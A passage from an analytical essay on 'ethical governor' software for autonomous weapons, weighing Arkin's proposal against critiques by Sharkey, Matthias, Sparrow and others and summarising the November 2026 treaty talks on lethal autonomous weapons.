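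Arkin bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

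These figures are disturbing, but there are no comparable figures for robots. "Mistreated" also includes kicking someone or damaging property needlessly, so the 10% is not a rate of unlawful killing. Robots might also kill fewer civilians in anger but more by mistake. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements soldiers kill one civilian in anger and ten by mistake. A robot that never acts in anger but makes twice as many mistakes would kill 20 civilians instead of 11.

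Arkin's point about self-protection is perhaps his best, because it doesn't depend on any advance in AI. But it applies equally to a remote-controlled robot, whose operator isn't in danger either and can also wait. It therefore supports keeping soldiers out of the line of fire more than it supports letting machines choose targets. Arkin could reply that operators still make bad decisions from a distance, and he cites reports that faulted drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

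The roboticist Noel Sharkey objects to the comparison itself. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) describes a care home whose owner saves money by letting the residents freeze, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey thinks that calling robots "ethical" or "humane" leads people to credit them with compassion and judgement that their programs don't contain. This is a fair warning about language, but it doesn't address Arkin's prediction that governed robots would kill fewer civilians.

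### Civilians and proportionality as predicates

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. To apply these principles, a prover needs predicates such as "civilian" and "excessive", and someone or something has to determine when they are true.

Sharkey argues that "civilian" has no definition that a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition, Protocol I, defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The negative definition is not a problem for logic by itself:

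∀x(Civilian(x) ↔ ¬Combatant(x))

Protocol I requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. A robot that had to prove someone was a combatant before firing would follow this rule automatically.

Sharkey's objection is stronger against the proof that someone is a combatant. In a war against insurgents, fighters don't wear uniforms. Sharkey writes that sensors may establish that something is a person but not much more, and that robots lack the common sense to interpret what the person is doing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier has to understand people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do so.

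Both texts date from 2012, and image recognition has improved enormously since, so it would be rash to rely on their claims about what machines will never do. But better image recognition doesn't reveal why a man is running towards a checkpoint. Soldiers misjudge this too, and Arkin's robot has the advantage that it can wait until the man is very close.

Another problem is that the governor ignores the remaining uncertainty once a target identification passes a threshold. If the threshold is 95% and the robot is 96% certain of a target, the later steps treat the identification as true. If the robot's certainties are accurate, about four in every hundred attacks approved at that level would be on the wrong target. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of wrong attacks, but someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

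Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that minimize collateral damage. Software can help, and the US military already used a program called "bugsplat" for this. But in his example, such software might only reduce the number of children killed at a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack might achieve. He considers this a qualitative and subjective decision that an accountable commander has to make.

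Sharkey is somewhat unfair to the governor when he writes that it has no inference engine, since the prototype's interpreter derives conclusions from its constraints. The governor also has an answer to the hard problem in its table of acceptable damage, but the table only records a judgement that people have already made about a whole category of attacks. People also have to classify each target's importance and decide whether a taxi's occupants count as "low" damage.

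The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects the whole approach. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the concept of an ethical governor "misleading and dangerous" and argues that it doesn't properly address the moral problems it is meant to solve. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), he said that autonomous war robots could be justified only in an alternative universe. This claim is probably too sweeping, since a robot that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea hardly needs the predicate "civilian".

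### A fighter in an apartment building

A harder case shows what the prover would need. A man fires a rocket at a patrol and runs into an apartment building. An armed aircraft overhead has to establish whether it may bomb the building. The attack is lawful only if all of the following premises are true, apart from the last, which the governor adds:

| Premise | Who could supply it | In time? |
|---|---|---|
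| The man who went in is the man who fired | The aircraft's cameras | Yes, if they never lost sight of him |
| He is still inside, and has not surrendered or been disabled by a wound | Someone in the building | Probably not |
| The building has no special protection, for example as a hospital | Intelligence officers, from maps | Yes, unless its use has changed |
| The expected harm to civilians is not excessive | Intelligence officers for the number of residents, and a commander for the judgement | Only if the commander is available and the estimate is recent |
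| No other way of stopping him would do less harm | A commander who knows where other troops are | Perhaps |
| The mission requires the attack | Whoever wrote the rules of engagement | Yes |

Given these premises, the proof takes a few lines. But some of the premises can't be checked from the air, and others depend on human judgement.

Small changes in the numbers can also reverse the governor's decision. Suppose the staff have classified up to three civilian deaths as "low" damage and four to ten as "medium". The fighter has an importance of 2, and the aircraft estimates that three residents would die, so the governor allows the attack. If a family of two has come home unnoticed, the true figure is five, and the governor should have blocked the attack. If an officer then raised the fighter's importance to 3, the attack would be acceptable again. The legal test is whether those deaths are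 excessive, and neither the family's return nor the officer's new rating helps anyone judge that.

When a premise is missing, the 2006 fallback of stopping to consult the overseers is usually safer for the aircraft than it was for R2 in the hospital, because waiting does not harm the residents. The man may fire at the patrol again in the meantime, but in this respect the 2006 rule suits an armed robot better than a nursing robot.

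Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in their paper that a military robot's code would need a rule against harming noncombatants, "save perhaps for certain very special cases". The apartment building is presumably such a case, but they don't explain how to recognise one.

The paper advises against deploying robots in life-or-death situations without principles stated in clear English. Taken literally, this doesn't rule out the aircraft, because "Do not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage" is clear English. Commanders understand the rule and lawyers can argue about it, but nobody has a formula that applies it to a particular building. A more useful test would be whether people can state the principles in terms that somebody can check before the robot acts. An aircraft attacking a tank in an empty desert might pass this test. An attack on the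 apartment building fails it unless a commander judges the harm each time, in which case the machine is no longer choosing the target by itself.

### An enemy who knows the rules

The fighter may have chosen the apartment building because he knew that the aircraft would be less likely to attack it. An enemy who learned the governor's rules could exploit them without breaking into the software, by holding meetings in cemeteries, parking convoys beside hospitals and forcing civilians to stand near rocket launchers. The robot would still reach correct verdicts from true premises, but the enemy would have arranged the facts behind those premises.

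Feigned surrender is different because it makes a premise false. When an identified target surrenders, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. A fighter could raise his hands, wait for the robot to leave, and then pick up his rifle again. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that ethical reasoners of this kind assume the robot already has the answer to questions like "is that soldier surrendering?"

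That paper also describes another of Arkin's proposals, an adaptor that raises a "guilt" level when the robot learns it has acted unethically, and then makes the robot more cautious. An enemy might exploit this too, by staging civilian deaths and blaming the robot for them.

Soldiers face the same tricks, and the laws of war still bind them. The Taliban at the real funeral in 2006 survived because people followed the rules. A robot can also take more risks than a soldier, because if it is deceived, the army may lose only the robot. The army could send it close to a man with raised hands without endangering anyone on its own side.

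A squad that has seen one feigned surrender can warn others and adapt, whereas every robot with the same program will respond the same way until somebody changes it. Changing it is also risky, because a rule that ignored surrenders in areas where fighters had feigned them would lead to the deaths of people who really were surrendering.

Keeping the rules secret would make them harder to exploit. However, Matthias worries that governors would regulate ethics on the battlefield in an ad hoc way, "removed from public scrutiny and democratic control", and secrecy would make this worse. A government could publish the prohibitions and keep the thresholds and the table of acceptable damage secret. But many of the difficult cases depend on those numbers, and the public would still not know how many civilian deaths its army had agreed to accept.

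### Pressure to loosen the code

If one side's robots fire only when they are 95% certain of a target and the other side's robots fire at 60%, the first side may lose many encounters because its robots shoot second. Its commander then has a reason to lower the threshold, and the same reason applies again if the enemy lowers its own.

In the survey Arkin uses, just under 10% of soldiers and marines reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Arkin also cites an account of American combat commanders in Vietnam who saw the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic". He blames such failings on human nature and hopes to build robots that don't share them. But people would set the robots' thresholds, including some commanders like these.

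Some of the governor's settings are easier to change than others. Two people are needed to change a prohibition that comes from the laws of war. Raising a target's importance from 2 to 5, which increases the acceptable damage from "low" to "high", only requires entering a different number in the mission's parameters. A commander under pressure would probably raise the target's importance first, and could truthfully say that all the prohibitions were still in force.

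The need for speed might also tempt decision-makers to leave out the ethical component. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* notes that a weapon would be of little use if it was still working out how its operators might misuse it while an enemy was attacking.

Arkin's main safeguard is that changing a constraint leaves a record, whereas a unit that quietly relaxes its rules may not leave one. Forced overrides are also reported to lawyers. These records could deter some abuses if the lawyers are independent and act on the reports. They are less likely to help when the government itself wants looser rules or when the army is losing.

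As Sharkey points out, a strike can hinder military objectives by turning the local population against the attackers. A commander who expects this has a military reason to keep the threshold for striking high. But the pressure to lower it is greatest in the first few seconds of a fight between machines, when local opinion matters least.

### Who is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong because somebody must be responsible for a war crime. According to Arkin and colleagues, Sparrow allows that the commanding officer could take the blame but thinks this would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. He also accepts that robots might one day be able to distinguish war crimes from legitimate force. His objection would remain, because even a very good robot might commit a crime that nobody could fairly answer for.

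Arkin and colleagues reply by designing a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, the operator has to log in with the date of her training and read each obligation in plain English, with related cases from the news. She accepts the obligations one at a time, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and types her name to take responsibility. The people who write the constraints are responsible for getting them right, and those who translate them into formulas are responsible for translating them accurately.

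An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user in two scenarios. One was the funeral, and the other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb and is then told to kill the one who is wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules in both. The test did not measure whether operators who see the rules follow them more often, which the group left for later experiments.

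A signature makes clear who accepted responsibility, but it doesn't make the acceptance fair. Suppose the operator has read every obligation and typed her name, and the robot's vision system then mistakes musical instruments at a wedding for rifles, an error she couldn't have foreseen from the rules. Matthias described the same difficulty in 2004 as a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, since operators can no longer predict what these machines will do.

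Arkin and colleagues accept this point and keep such learning out of the ethical components. That protects the rules from unpredictable change, but a robot that can recognise rifles today has almost certainly learned to do so from examples. The gap then occurs in the component that determines whether TargetDiscriminated is true.

Sharkey lists others who might be at fault, including the programmer, the manufacturer and the policymakers who chose to deploy the robot. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he quotes, answer that trying individuals is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on it could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey replies that without accountability many more civilians could be in danger. The disagreement is partly about facts, because if nobody faces punishment for a robot's mistakes, armies may deploy it carelessly,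 and the harm from additional attacks could outweigh the lives it saves in each one.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in 2015. They argued that even a robot that always chose the right target would not act for the right reasons, because it would have no reasons of its own. They compared it to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He may follow every rule and shoot only legitimate targets, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him.

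The governor replaces the care that a good soldier takes to spare civilians with a search for the release position that causes the fewest casualties. A proof would not supply that care. The aircraft's proof could list the facts that justify an attack, and the double-effect program described earlier can even represent what an agent intends, but deriving a formula about the value of civilian life is not the same as caring about it.

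One reply is that other things, such as saving lives, matter more. People in the apartment building would presumably prefer a machine that spares them for no reason to a well-meaning soldier who kills them by mistake. The objection seems to give some reason against using such weapons, but it does not show that this reason outweighs saving many lives.

Another reply is that the robot is a tool, so the relevant reasons are those of the people who send it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but argues that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He admits that the strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. The argument is much weaker if a missile guided by software is just a missile.

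Arkin and colleagues can't use the tool reply as freely, because they distinguish an autonomous robot, which makes its own decisions about lethal force, from one that acts as an extension of a soldier. The tool reply suits the 2006 proposal better, because its robots carry out a code that people chose and nobody has to claim that the robots care about it.

### The law after November 2026

International humanitarian law (the laws of war) already applies to autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether to adopt a new treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They discuss this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

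In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument, but left its legal status open. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to spend the next year negotiating a binding protocol on that basis. The protocol would have banned some autonomous weapons and regulated the others.

The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November but did not agree to negotiate binding rules. As A News reported, the experts received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form it should take, so a binding protocol remains possible.

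Most governments wanted more than this. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

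The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity. According to A News, it wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a ban would cover the simulated attack on the soldiers at the funeral even if the robot had a perfect proof that the attack was lawful. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the convoy, since the target is a group of vehicles with people inside.

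American policy permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous verification and validation, and realistic testing. Arkin, whose research the Army funded, told the journalist Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use his architecture.

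States that have joined Protocol I must also examine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but it has conducted its own formal reviews since 1947. A text in the ICRC's casebook describes the Protocol I review as "internal introspection, not external inspection", which depends on each government's good faith.

The demands in the US directive, Protocol I and the experts' elements concern human judgement, testing and predictability. The directive and Protocol I do not require a formal proof that an attack is permissible, and neither Human Rights Watch nor A News reports such a requirement in the elements. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC held that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force, for ethical as well as legal reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) tried to make "meaningful human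 control" precise enough for a treaty, starting from the objections that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war and would leave gaps in accountability.

Proofs could still help meet some of these demands. Engineers might prove that a weapon's software never releases a bomb outside the kill zone, as long as its position data are correct. Reviewers could count this as evidence of predictability, alongside tests of the navigation system. A proof that bombing the apartment building is permissible would help them much less, because they would have to ask who had judged that the expected deaths were not excessive.
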